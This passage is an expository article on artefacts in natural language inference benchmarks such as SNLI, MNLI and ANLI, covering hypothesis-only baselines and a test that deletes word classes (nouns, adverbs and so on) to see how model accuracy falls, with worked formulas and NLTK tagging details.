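# Removing word classes from NLI benchmarks to test whether they reward statistical artefacts or inference

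## NLI benchmarks and the artefacts found in them

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and neutral if it implies neither. Researchers have used collections of labelled pairs as benchmarks of language understanding since the mid-2000s. The largest of these collections later proved partly solvable without inference, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues to the label in their wording. One way to test for such clues is to delete a whole word class, such as nouns, and measure how far a model's accuracy falls.

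Take the premise "A nurse is pushing an empty wheelchair down a hospital corridor."

- Entailment: "There is a wheelchair in the corridor."
- Neutral: "The nurse is going to collect a patient."
- Contradiction: "The nurse is sitting in the wheelchair."

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same nurse at the same moment. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and one in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. Any NLI dataset has to settle whether paired sentences describe the same event, and this one does so by tying both sentences to a single photograph.

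NLI is an appealing task because a system needs a broad understanding of language to produce a single label. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, list word meaning, quantifiers, pronoun reference, tense, belief, modality and ambiguity among the things a system must handle to get the label right.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

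Before 2015, human-labelled NLI datasets were too small to train neural networks well, and the standard ones had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues then released the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. Its premises are captions that other people had written for photographs on Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw these captions without the photographs and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instruction for each new caption determined its label, so the three labels came out in equal numbers.

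For about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, including all of the development and test sets, four more workers chose a label without seeing the original one. The final label needed three of the five votes, and 98% of the checked pairs had one that did. This suggests that the labels are mostly sound and that SNLI's problems have another source.

Williams and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which has about 433,000 pairs. They replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" evaluation sets draw on five of these genres, and the "mismatched" evaluation sets draw on the other five. MNLI was a good deal harder than SNLI for the systems of the day. The strongest model they trained labelled 86.7% of SNLI pairs correctly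 and 72.3% of matched MNLI pairs.

Those percentages are accuracies, the share of test pairs that a model labels correctly. Chance level, the accuracy of guessing at random among the three labels, is about one third. The labels are almost equally common, so always choosing the most common one scores only slightly higher. Most papers report this majority-class score as the baseline.

### BERT, RoBERTa and fine-tuning

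From late 2018, the usual way to get a high NLI score was to fine-tune a pre-trained model, an approach Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established in *BERT*. They first trained a network on some 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. To fine-tune the network for NLI, they added a small output layer for the three labels, fed in premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and adjusted all of its parameters on labelled pairs. Three passes through the training data were enough. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, reached 84.6% on matched MNLI, and BERT-large, with 340 million, reached 86.7%.

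In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design but changed its training. They trained for longer, used 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, and dropped the next-sentence prediction task. RoBERTa and BERT are the two models used in the original corruption experiments.

### What the writing task left behind

An artefact is a regularity that is introduced when a dataset is made and that predicts the label without being part of the task. In SNLI and MNLI, artefacts could come from the way the sentences were collected. Workers had to write a false sentence about one caption after another, and nothing in the set-up rewarded variety. A worker could write that nobody is there for almost any photograph of people.

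Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, went looking for these habits by scoring every word in the hypotheses against every label with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The score is zero when a word and a label are independent, and it rises as they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. 100 was added to the raw counts to keep rare words from topping the list by chance.

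Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Entailments often contained generic nouns such as "animal" and "instrument", apparently because workers replaced "dog" or "guitar" with a broader word to make a statement that was safely true. Vague quantities like "some" and "at least" served the same purpose. Neutral hypotheses tended to add details that the premise neither confirmed nor ruled out, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite", or a clause beginning with "because". Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

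Some of these artefacts may come from the instructions given to SNLI's workers, which included a worked example beginning with "Two dogs are running through a field." Its entailment, "There are animals outdoors", drops the number and contains two of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of entailment. Its neutral sentence has puppies running "to catch a stick", a purpose clause of the kind neutral hypotheses tend to have. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but nobody repeated the collection with a different example to test this.

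Williams and colleagues had already noticed the negation pattern in MNLI, their own dataset. They report that 31% of development pairs contain a negation and that 48% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with the third that an even split would give.

The word "sleeping" has become the stock example, and it needs some care. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, calculated for each word the share of hypotheses containing it that carry a given label:

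p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In SNLI, a hypothesis containing "sleeping" has a 0.88 probability of being labelled a contradiction, based on 108 occurrences. The probability is 0.91 for "asleep" and 0.95 for "sleeps". Most of the photographs show people doing things, so a hypothesis that says the person is asleep contradicts nearly any caption. One of Bowman and colleagues' sample pairs has a premise about a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping".

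*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the corruption test, cites this finding as 90% of SNLI's contradictions containing "sleep" or a variant of it. This reverses the statistic, which is that 90% of hypotheses containing the word are contradictions. Very few contradictions contain it. Gururangan and colleagues list the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, and none occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses. The error does not affect the corruption experiments, but it makes the artefacts look much cruder than they are. A model that used only this cue would gain almost no accuracy, so a high score without inference has to come from many weak cues combined.

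A pair can contain an artefact and still be labelled correctly, since a dog is an animal and a sleeping man is not inspecting a uniform. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the mix of examples, so they doubt that deleting the easy ones would fix it. Removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mainly in entailments and neutral pairs, creating a new artefact favouring those labels.

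### Labelling the hypothesis without the premise

A direct way to measure the total effect of these cues is to hide the premise. The correct NLI label depends on two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis, called a hypothesis-only baseline, should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues built theirs with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs. Poliak and colleagues used a neural sentence encoder. Both tools were much weaker than BERT.

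| Evaluation set | Majority class | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

On SNLI, a classifier that never sees the premise scores about double the baseline. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) independently reported the same effect, with a score of 63.3%. MNLI is less affected, perhaps because of its variety of genres, but the gain of nearly 20 points over the baseline is still large.

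Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets. It beat the majority class on six and did no better on the other four, which shows that the method does not find cues in every dataset. The biggest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

However, a high hypothesis-only score does not always come from artefacts. In one dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only baseline reached 86.6%, while always guessing the majority class would score 65.4%. Many of the dataset's hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias, because the model is using a regularity of the real world.

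Gururangan and colleagues also tested full models, which see the premise as well as the hypothesis. They divided each test set into the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, the same model scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, but 72.7% is also far above chance on pairs where the wording of the hypothesis had misled the simpler classifier. The models were using the premise as well as the artefacts, and overall accuracy doesn't separate the two.

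### ANLI, a dataset written against a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) responded by changing the writing task. For its dataset, ANLI, a worker received a passage and a target label and had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would label wrongly. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later two. Other workers then checked whether the target labels were correct for the hypotheses that had fooled the model. This process discourages the old formulas because a model that associates "nobody" with contradiction will probably label a contradiction containing "nobody" correctly, so the worker has to write something else.

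The first of three rounds used BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI, as the opponent. The second and third used a set of RoBERTa models that were also trained on the pairs from earlier rounds. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check, while the training sets also include the failed attempts.

| Dataset | Source of premises | Training | Development | Test |
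|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of English | 392,702 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| ANLI round 1 | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ANLI round 2 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ANLI round 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

ANLI is much harder than MNLI. RoBERTa trained on all the available data labelled 91.0% of matched MNLI examples correctly, but only 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% of the examples in the three ANLI rounds.

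Nie and colleagues tested ANLI for artefacts by training hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa. A version trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, which is at or below chance, so the cues in those older datasets do not help on ANLI. Adding ANLI's own training data raised the scores to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so ANLI has some cues of its own. Nie and colleagues describe these scores as slightly above chance and attribute them to the bias that always remains in how people phrase things. "Slightly" understates the first-round score, which is more than 16 points above chance.

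In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa with the premise beat RoBERTa without it by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test sets are, but it also means that the models of the time showed very little inference on those rounds for a further test to disrupt.

### The question behind the corruption test

Hiding the premise exposes only cues in the hypothesis, so a benchmark could pass that check and still reward some shallow match between the two sentences. Talman, Apidianaki, Chatzikyriakidis and Tiedemann proposed keeping both sentences but removing word classes from them. Without its nouns, the premise about the nurse reads "A is pushing an empty down a", and the contradiction reads "The is sitting in the". A person could hardly tell how the two are related. Talman and colleagues argue that if a model still labels most such pairs correctly, the dataset probably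 contains artefacts that guide it, and that if accuracy falls a long way, the original sentences were a proper test of reasoning. They applied this method to MNLI and ANLI to find out whether a high score on each dataset depends on what the sentences mean.

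## Predicting how accuracy should fall before running the test

Talman and colleagues expected models to do badly on sentences that had lost a word class. They did not say how badly, so the test needs a prediction before anyone can call a fall in accuracy large or small. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. A reader who finds the label by inference needs the words of the deleted class.
2. The corruption, meaning the fixed rule that deletes those words from every sentence, leaves nothing that could replace them.
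3. A model still labels most of the corrupted pairs correctly.
4. Therefore the model relies on something other than inference, and the dataset supplies it.

Testing a model shows whether it still gets the labels right. The claims about what a reader needs and what remains after the words are removed are harder to check, because they hold for some sentence pairs but not others.

Talman and colleagues list nine randomly chosen MNLI pairs that BERT labelled correctly without their nouns. One has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A person who assumes that both sentences concern the same things can also label this a contradiction, because the label depends mostly on the quantifiers. In another pair, somebody "is set up by his and then ambushed", and the hypothesis is "is out to get him". A reader could guess from the verbs that this is an entailment.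 But the list also includes "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", another entailment, which nobody could infer from the words that remain. BERT labelled that pair correctly either by luck or by using some cue, but it could have inferred the other two labels from the remaining words.

A model may also fill in the missing words. Talman and colleagues concede that BERT might handle incomplete sentences better because it was trained to predict hidden words. They raise this possibility for models trained on corrupted sentences and tested on intact ones, but it applies at least as well when the test sentences are incomplete.

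The final step also has a gap, because a model can label some hypotheses correctly from general knowledge, without using inference or artefacts. One example is "Experts were sentient" in Poliak and colleagues' data.

### What deletion does to the correct label

Corruption experiments score the model's answers against the original labels, which may no longer fit the damaged pairs. Deletion can affect a pair in four ways:

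- The original label stays correct.
- A different label becomes correct.
- No label applies, because the remaining words do not make a statement.
- The original label is recoverable, because a reader can restore enough of what is missing.

Natural logic, a set of rules for judging inferences directly on ordinary sentences, helps to sort out which deletions do what. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, turn a premise into a hypothesis through a series of small edits and work out what each edit does to the meaning. Dropping a modifier usually produces a weaker statement that follows from the original, so "eat quickly" entails "eat". In a later paper, *An extended model of natural logic*, they work out the effect of many other deletions:

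| Deleted words | Before and after | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| red | red car / car | The original entails the shorter version |
| not | didn't sleep / did sleep | Exactly one is true |
| former | former student / student | Both cannot be true |
| alleged | alleged spy / spy | Neither settles the other |
| managed to | he managed to escape / he escaped | Equivalent |
| refused to | he refused to fight / he fought | Both cannot be true |
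| wanted to | he wanted to fly / he flew | Neither settles the other |

These relations compare a sentence with its own shortened version. What happens to an NLI label depends on the other sentence too. Take the premise "A nurse is pushing an empty wheelchair" and three hypotheses:

- "The nurse is pushing an empty wheelchair" is an entailment.
- "The nurse is pushing an old wheelchair" is neutral.
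- "The nurse is pushing a full wheelchair" is a contradiction.

Without its adjective, each hypothesis reads "The nurse is pushing a wheelchair", which the premise entails. The deletion keeps the first label the same and changes the other two to entailment.

If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails anything weaker than that hypothesis, so weakening the hypothesis cannot make an entailment label wrong. Weakening the premise cannot make a neutral label wrong, because if the stronger premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the weaker one doesn't either. The table lists every case for an ordinary modifier.

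| Deletion weakens | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis | Stays | Stays or becomes entailment | Stays, or becomes neutral or entailment |
| The premise | Stays or becomes neutral | Stays | Stays or becomes neutral |

No cell turns another label into contradiction, so a corruption that weakens both sentences can remove contradictions but not create them. If a model reasoned perfectly over sentences without adjectives, many of its apparent errors would be pairs originally labelled contradiction that it now labelled neutral or entailment. This pattern would be visible in the accuracy for each label but not in overall accuracy.

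Negative contexts reverse the direction of entailment. In one of MacCartney and Manning's examples, the premise is that there has been no confirmed case of locally acquired rabies in the past two years. The hypothesis, "No rabies cases have been confirmed", does not follow, because somebody may have caught rabies abroad or three years ago. Dropping a qualifier after "no" makes the claim stronger. The same happens after "few", "without" and "fail to", and in a clause beginning with "if". After "most", the shorter version neither follows from the original nor entails it.

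#### Adjectives

People's judgements mostly support the rule for ordinary adjectives. In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch took sentences from news text, deleted one adjective from each and asked five workers whether the original implied the shortened version. For a control sample of 100 randomly chosen adjective-noun combinations, the answer was yes in 96% of cases.

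They expected different results for words like "alleged" and "expected", since an alleged thief may not be a thief. Yet 80% of these deletions also preserved the truth of the sentence, because the rest of the sentence often makes the difference irrelevant. A plan to deal with an expected surge in unemployment is still a plan to deal with a surge. For words like "fake" and "mock", the result depended on the noun. Workers accepted that someone who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but not that a prisoner subjected to a mock execution had been executed. Natural logic's entry for "alleged" is correct for the words in isolation but doesn't reliably predict how people read whole sentences.

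The 96% figure shows that deleting an adjective nearly always weakens a sentence. It does not show that 96% of NLI labels stay the same, because a weaker sentence can still change a pair from contradiction to entailment, as in the example of the full wheelchair.

#### Negation

Deleting "not" should lower accuracy more than deleting any other single word. The premise "The corridor is not empty" entails "There is something in the corridor", but without "not" the premise contradicts that hypothesis. Taggers usually class "not" as an adverb, so removing adverbs should reverse some labels.

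The number of labels that should reverse when "not" is deleted depends on the dataset. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that a system can often ignore the negations in existing benchmarks and still choose the right label. They also found negation to be under-represented there, which seems at odds with the 31% of MNLI development pairs in which Williams and colleagues counted one. How often the negation decides the label matters more for the prediction than how often it appears, so deleting "not" from the original benchmarks should reverse fewer labels than logic alone suggests. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), Hossain and colleagues built new test pairs by adding negation to the main verbs of existing ones, and people then labelled the new pairs by hand.

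#### Pairs with no correct label

Natural logic compares sentences, so it does not apply when a deletion leaves only a fragment. The example in the table above removes "refused to" from "he refused to fight" and keeps "fight". A corruption that deletes verbs removes both "refused" and "fight", leaving "he to". Such fragments are neither true nor false, so they cannot entail or contradict each other.

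Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) define this case formally in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. Let f be an ideal judge that assigns the correct label to every input x. A change π is destructive if f(π(x)) is undefined, meaning that no available label fits the changed input. In their view, even neutral does not fit, because a neutral hypothesis is a sentence unrelated to the premise, and a jumble of words is not a sentence.

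Whether a given deletion is destructive has to be tested. Gupta and colleagues tested several changes by showing crowd workers 100 changed sentences of each type, mixed with untouched ones, and taking the majority verdict of three workers. One change deleted the half of a text's words that mattered least to the model. Workers found 86% of the results meaningless, against 8% of the untouched sentences. A deletion that looks devastating can therefore leave a fair number of sentences readable, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many NLI pairs become unusable without their nouns, because it comes from a different kind of deletion and concerns single texts. Talman and colleagues support their own judgement with examples of damaged pairs, but did not ask people to label them.

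#### Missing words that a reader can restore

Ordinary language repeats information, so a reader can often recover a missing word or do without it. Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, found some evidence of this for adjectives. They chose 500 adjective-noun combinations and, for each, found three sentences in which the writer had used the adjective and three in which the noun stood alone. They then asked people whether the sentence without the adjective implied the version with it. People said yes more readily when the writer had originally used the adjective. For instance, in a sentence about investor confidence in the US financial system, the surrounding words already make clear which system is meant.

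This matters for the corruption test, which deletes adjectives that writers chose to include, but its importance should not be exaggerated. In the companion study's control sample, 73% of the shortened sentences left open whether the missing adjective applied, so readers could have recovered it in at most 27% of cases.

Genre also affects how much an adjective adds. The main part of the adjective study collected judgements on 5,560 pairs made by adding a common adjective to a noun that had none. The adjective left the meaning unchanged in 36% of the combinations from internet forum posts, while the great majority of adjectives in image captions added something. People readily infer "sandy beach" from "beach" and "little baby" from "baby", but "control" does not imply "little control". If the same holds for writers' own adjectives, deleting them should lower accuracy more on SNLI, which uses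 photo captions, than on parts of MNLI.

A deleted word that a model can recover threatens the test only if the answer depends on that word. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) damaged the input of reading tests in a similar way, and they distinguish whether a reader can restore the missing material from whether the answer depends on it. When the material is both restorable and necessary, a model may fill the gap and reason as usual, which makes the item look solvable without the deleted words.

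### Three ideal responses to a meaningless pair

When a pair really has lost its meaning, a sensible model still has to choose one of three labels, all of them wrong or undefined, and the experiment scores its choice against the original label. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) describes three possible responses to scrambled word order, two of which also apply directly to deletion.

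A model might treat the pair as having no truth value and answer neutral every time. It might fail to interpret the words and choose each label with equal probability. Or it might give the same label it would have given to the intact pair.

On a balanced test set of 3,000 pairs, with 1,000 for each label, the always-neutral model gets only the 1,000 neutral pairs right, so its accuracy is one third. The guessing model gets about 333 pairs of each label right, so its accuracy is also about one third. The model whose predictions don't change when words are removed keeps its original accuracy, a.

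| Response | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Even guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| As if undamaged | As before | As before | As before | a |

The one-third figure does not depend on how a model guesses. Suppose it answers entailment, neutral and contradiction with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, whatever the pair. Each label is correct for a third of the pairs, so

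expected accuracy = q₁/3 + q₂/3 + q₃/3 = 1/3

because the three probabilities add up to one. This is why one third serves as the chance level for a balanced dataset. In an unbalanced one, the strategies come apart. If 40% of the pairs were neutral, always answering neutral would score 40% and even guessing would still score 33.3%. Luck matters as well: on 3,000 pairs, the score of an even guesser has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

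The always-neutral model and the guesser would have the same overall accuracy, but their confidence can distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should choose at random and assign its choice a probability close to one third, whereas the always-neutral model could be completely certain. Sinha and colleagues are more tolerant of the always-neutral model, since on a strict theory of meaning a sentence without a truth value neither follows from another nor contradicts it.

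A model that ignores word order will give a scrambled sentence the same label as the original, because all the words are still there. Deleting words can change its label, because the model then has less information. Only models that made no use of the deleted class, or that can make up for its loss, are sure to keep all their answers. Sinha and colleagues also note that a model of this type can never score higher on damaged sentences than on intact ones, and that the real models they tested on scrambled sentences sometimes did.

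### From dependence on a word class to an expected accuracy

Most real datasets will contain some pairs that need the deleted class and some that do not. With a little algebra, we can use the share of each to predict how far accuracy should fall.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the pairs and guesses the rest. If c is the chance level, its accuracy on intact pairs is

a = s + (1 − s)c

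which means that s(1 − c) = a − c. The right-hand side is the model's accuracy above chance.

Now delete a word class. Let p be the share of the solved pairs that the model can no longer solve without it, and assume that the model guesses on those. It still knows the answer to (1 − p)s of all the pairs and guesses the others:

expected accuracy = (1 − p)s + [1 − (1 − p)s]c

Multiplying out gives c + (1 − p)s(1 − c), and replacing s(1 − c) with a − c gives

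expected accuracy = c + (1 − p)(a − c) = (1 − p)a + pc

Predicted accuracy falls linearly from a at p = 0, where the model never needs the removed word class, to chance at p = 1, where it always does.

An experiment measures accuracy before and after corruption, and the aim is to find p. Rearranging the formula gives the retained share, which is accuracy above chance after corruption divided by accuracy above chance before it:

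retained share = (corrupted accuracy − c) / (a − c) = 1 − p

Suppose a model scores 80% on 3,000 balanced pairs, and that 40% of the pairs it has solved need nouns. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Intact pairs | Without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model solves | 2,100 | 1,260 |
| Pairs it guesses | 900 | 1,740 |
| Correct guesses | 300 | 580 |
| Total correct | 2,400 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 61.3% |

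The retained share is (61.3 − 33.3) / (80 − 33.3), or 0.6, which matches the 60% of solved pairs that did not need nouns.

Relative scores and raw point falls can both mislead. Dividing 61.3 by 80 suggests that the model kept 77% of its performance, but by that measure a model reduced to pure guessing would have kept 42%. Sugawara and colleagues report relative scores of this kind without correcting for chance, so their percentages don't measure the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept. Raw point falls can mislead when comparing datasets because they depend on the starting accuracy. If the model had started at 50%, the same 40% dependence on nouns would have lowered its accuracy to 43.3%, a fall of 6.7 points instead of 18.7.

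The correction makes the result more sensitive to sampling error when the original accuracy is low. At 45% accuracy on 1,200 pairs, roughly as in ANLI's third round, the margin above chance is 11.7 points and the standard error of a single accuracy score is about 1.4 points. An error of that size in the corrupted score changes the retained share by 0.12, compared with 0.03 if the margin were 46.7 points.

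The formula also assumes that a model guesses whenever a pair has lost something it needs. Pairs whose correct label has changed break this assumption. A model that reads such a pair correctly gives the new label, which the experiment marks wrong, so it scores zero where a guesser would average one third. If 1,260 of the 2,100 solved pairs keep their labels, 630 become meaningless and 210 acquire a new label that the model finds, the model now guesses on 630 + 900 pairs and gets 510 of them right. Its total is 1,770, or 59%, and the retained share is 0.55 instead of 0.6. This score is lower than in the first version of the example, even though the model did more inference.

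A retained share of 0.6 can also arise in more than one way. The model may depend entirely on nouns for 40% of the solved pairs and not at all for the rest, or it may depend on them a little for every solved pair, so that its chance of being right on each falls from 100% to 73%. Both produce an accuracy of 61.3%. The formula is the same, but in the second case p is an average loss rather than a count of pairs. Comparing the model's answers pair by pair over several training runs would help to distinguish the two cases.

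The formula also does not predict a retained share of zero for a dataset without artefacts. Some pairs keep their labels without nouns, such as the one with "not all" and "every single", and readers can work out the missing nouns in others. A fair prediction would come from having people label the same corrupted pairs. If they retained 0.25 of their accuracy above chance and a model retained 0.6, the gap of 0.35 would need explaining. Without a human figure, calling accuracy after corruption "high" or "low" depends on someone's impression of how bad the sentences look.

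### Success and failure do not count equally

Sugawara and colleagues remove the features needed for some skill from a test item and check whether a model still answers correctly. Let f be a model, x an item with the correct answer y, and σ a corruption that removes those features. If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, the item is solvable without them. If f(x) = y but f(σ(x)) ≠ y, this model failed without them, but another might succeed. Because a single success shows that a solution exists, their method needs only one reasonably good model. It does not apply to items that the model got wrong before the corruption.

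The rule needs care because a model choosing among three labels will guess right about a third of the time. In the example above, 840 solved pairs need nouns, and the model will guess about 280 of them correctly. Each correct guess wrongly suggests that the pair didn't need nouns. A correct answer on a single pair is therefore weak evidence. The retained share is safer because it subtracts the expected number of correct guesses from the total.

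Applied to a whole dataset, the rule makes the retained share a lower bound on the share of solved pairs that do not require the deleted words to be present. A retained share of 0.6 indicates that at least about 60% of the pairs the model had solved do not require them, but it does not show that the remaining 40% do. The 60% can include pairs for which the model filled in the missing words, so the bound is about which words must appear in the text, not what a reader must know.

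This is a problem for half of the original argument. Talman and colleagues read a large fall in accuracy as a sign of a good dataset, but that treats a model's failure as informative about the dataset, which the rule does not allow. A model may fail because it was not trained on sentences without nouns. This is an example of distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data.

A model may also fail because the corruption has deleted the artefacts. Many of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found belong to the word classes that the test removes: "animal" and "instrument" are nouns, "tall" and "sad" are adjectives, and "never" is an adverb. If a model labels a pair as entailment whenever the hypothesis contains "animal", removing the nouns lowers its accuracy, just as it would for a model that had worked out that a dog is an animal. Talman and colleagues partly allow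 for this when they write that low accuracy suggests a lack of artefacts "in this setting", meaning among the remaining words, but their abstract omits this restriction.

Testing more models can strengthen the evidence in only one direction. Suppose two models solve the same 2,100 intact pairs, but when nouns are removed, one retains 0.6 of its accuracy above chance and the other retains 0.8. The higher figure sets the bound, and adding weaker models cannot lower it.

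## Choosing word classes and removing them

The retained share for nouns or adverbs depends on which words a computer program assigned to that class, and some assignments are surprising. The usual scheme classes "nothing" as a noun and "not" as an adverb, so removing every noun also removes some of the negation.

Talman and colleagues corrupted their data with the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a free Python library for processing text. The procedure is short:

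1. Split each sentence into tokens.
2. Run a tagger, which assigns a word class to every token. Talman and colleagues used NLTK's averaged perceptron tagger, which chooses a tag from a word's spelling, its neighbours and the tags of the words before it.
3. Delete every token of the chosen class from both the premise and the hypothesis.
4. Join up what is left, with no mark where the deleted words stood.
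5. Keep the gold label, which is the label people gave to the intact pair.

Tagging has to come before any deletion because the tagger relies on neighbouring words. NLTK's standard tokeniser splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and "n't" is tagged as an adverb. Removing adverbs therefore leaves "ca", which appears only where a negation was deleted and so shows that there was one. Changing "ca" to "can" and "wo" (from "won't") to "will" after the deletion prevents this.

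Talman and colleagues made 14 corrupted versions of MNLI. Eight lack a single class, one lacks both nouns and pronouns, and five keep only certain classes and drop everything else. Here is what some of these rules do to an invented pair labelled contradiction:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The nurse has not moved the two empty wheelchairs, and nobody can find her. | She quickly moved both wheelchairs. |
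| Remove nouns | The has not moved the two empty, and can find her. | She quickly moved both. |
| Remove verbs | The nurse not the two empty wheelchairs, and nobody her. | She quickly both wheelchairs. |
| Remove adverbs | The nurse has moved the two empty wheelchairs, and nobody can find her. | She moved both wheelchairs. |
| Remove adjectives | The nurse has not moved the two wheelchairs, and nobody can find her. | She quickly moved both wheelchairs. |
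| Remove determiners | nurse has not moved two empty wheelchairs, and nobody can find her. | She quickly moved wheelchairs. |
| Keep nouns and verbs | nurse has moved wheelchairs nobody can find | moved wheelchairs |
| Keep nouns, verbs and adverbs | nurse has not moved wheelchairs nobody can find | quickly moved wheelchairs |

Removing adverbs produces two fluent sentences, and the premise now entails the hypothesis, although the gold label is still contradiction.

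Removing one word class tests whether a model needs it, while keeping only a few classes tests whether they are enough. The results can differ because one word can substitute for another. A model might manage with either "not" or "nobody" present, but fail when both are removed. If it can still label a pair from the nouns and verbs alone, it doesn't need any of the other words, individually or together.

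The keep-only versions also delete much more of the text. On MNLI's evaluation data, they delete at least 44% of all tokens, and the version that keeps only nouns and verbs deletes 57%. Removing only the nouns deletes 25%.

### What each class contains

Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011), in *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, proposed the twelve classes that NLTK's *Tagset Mapping* module uses. They formed the classes by grouping the tags already used in treebanks, which are collections of hand-tagged text. For English, they grouped the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, so the words in each class depend on the rules that treebank's annotators followed. Santorini (1990) sets out those rules in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*.

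The table combines them with Talman and colleagues' counts for MNLI's matched development set, which they used for testing. The total of 323,294 tokens is the number of words a keep-only version keeps plus the number it deletes.

| Class | Examples | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | nurse, London, today, nothing | 81,882 | 25.3% |
| Verbs | push, is, has, can, must | 57,914 | 17.9% |
| Determiners | the, a, this, every, some, no | 32,921 | 10.2% |
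| Adjectives | empty, third, many, most | 23,724 | 7.3% |
| Pronouns | she, it, her, their | 20,526 | 6.3% |
| Adverbs | quickly, very, then, not, never | 17,639 | 5.5% |
| Conjunctions | and, but, or, nor | 9,458 | 2.9% |
| Numerals | two, 1858 | 4,233 | 1.3% |
| Prepositions, particles, punctuation and other tokens | in, without, if, because, to | 74,997 | 23.2% |

Penn's classes follow grammar more than meaning. "Wool" in "wool sweater" is a noun, but "woollen" is an adjective. Quantifiers belong to several classes: "every" is a determiner, "most" is an adjective and "two" is a numeral. Removing numerals leaves "third" in place because ordinals are adjectives.

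Lists of examples can misclassify such words. Bond Lab's *Universal Tag Set*, a web page summarising the twelve classes, classifies "most" as a determiner, "fourth" as a numeral and "if" as a conjunction, none of which fits the Penn rules. Printing the most common words the program deleted is a safer check.

Talman and colleagues never removed the classes in the last row on their own. The Penn Treebank tagset uses the same tag for prepositions and words like "if" and "because", so these words remain in all nine versions that remove named classes. Removing nouns therefore leaves in place one cue for neutral, the clause beginning with "because". For example, BERT correctly labelled as neutral a hypothesis that read "you away from your because it is more important to you" after its nouns were removed.

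### Why no single deletion removes negation

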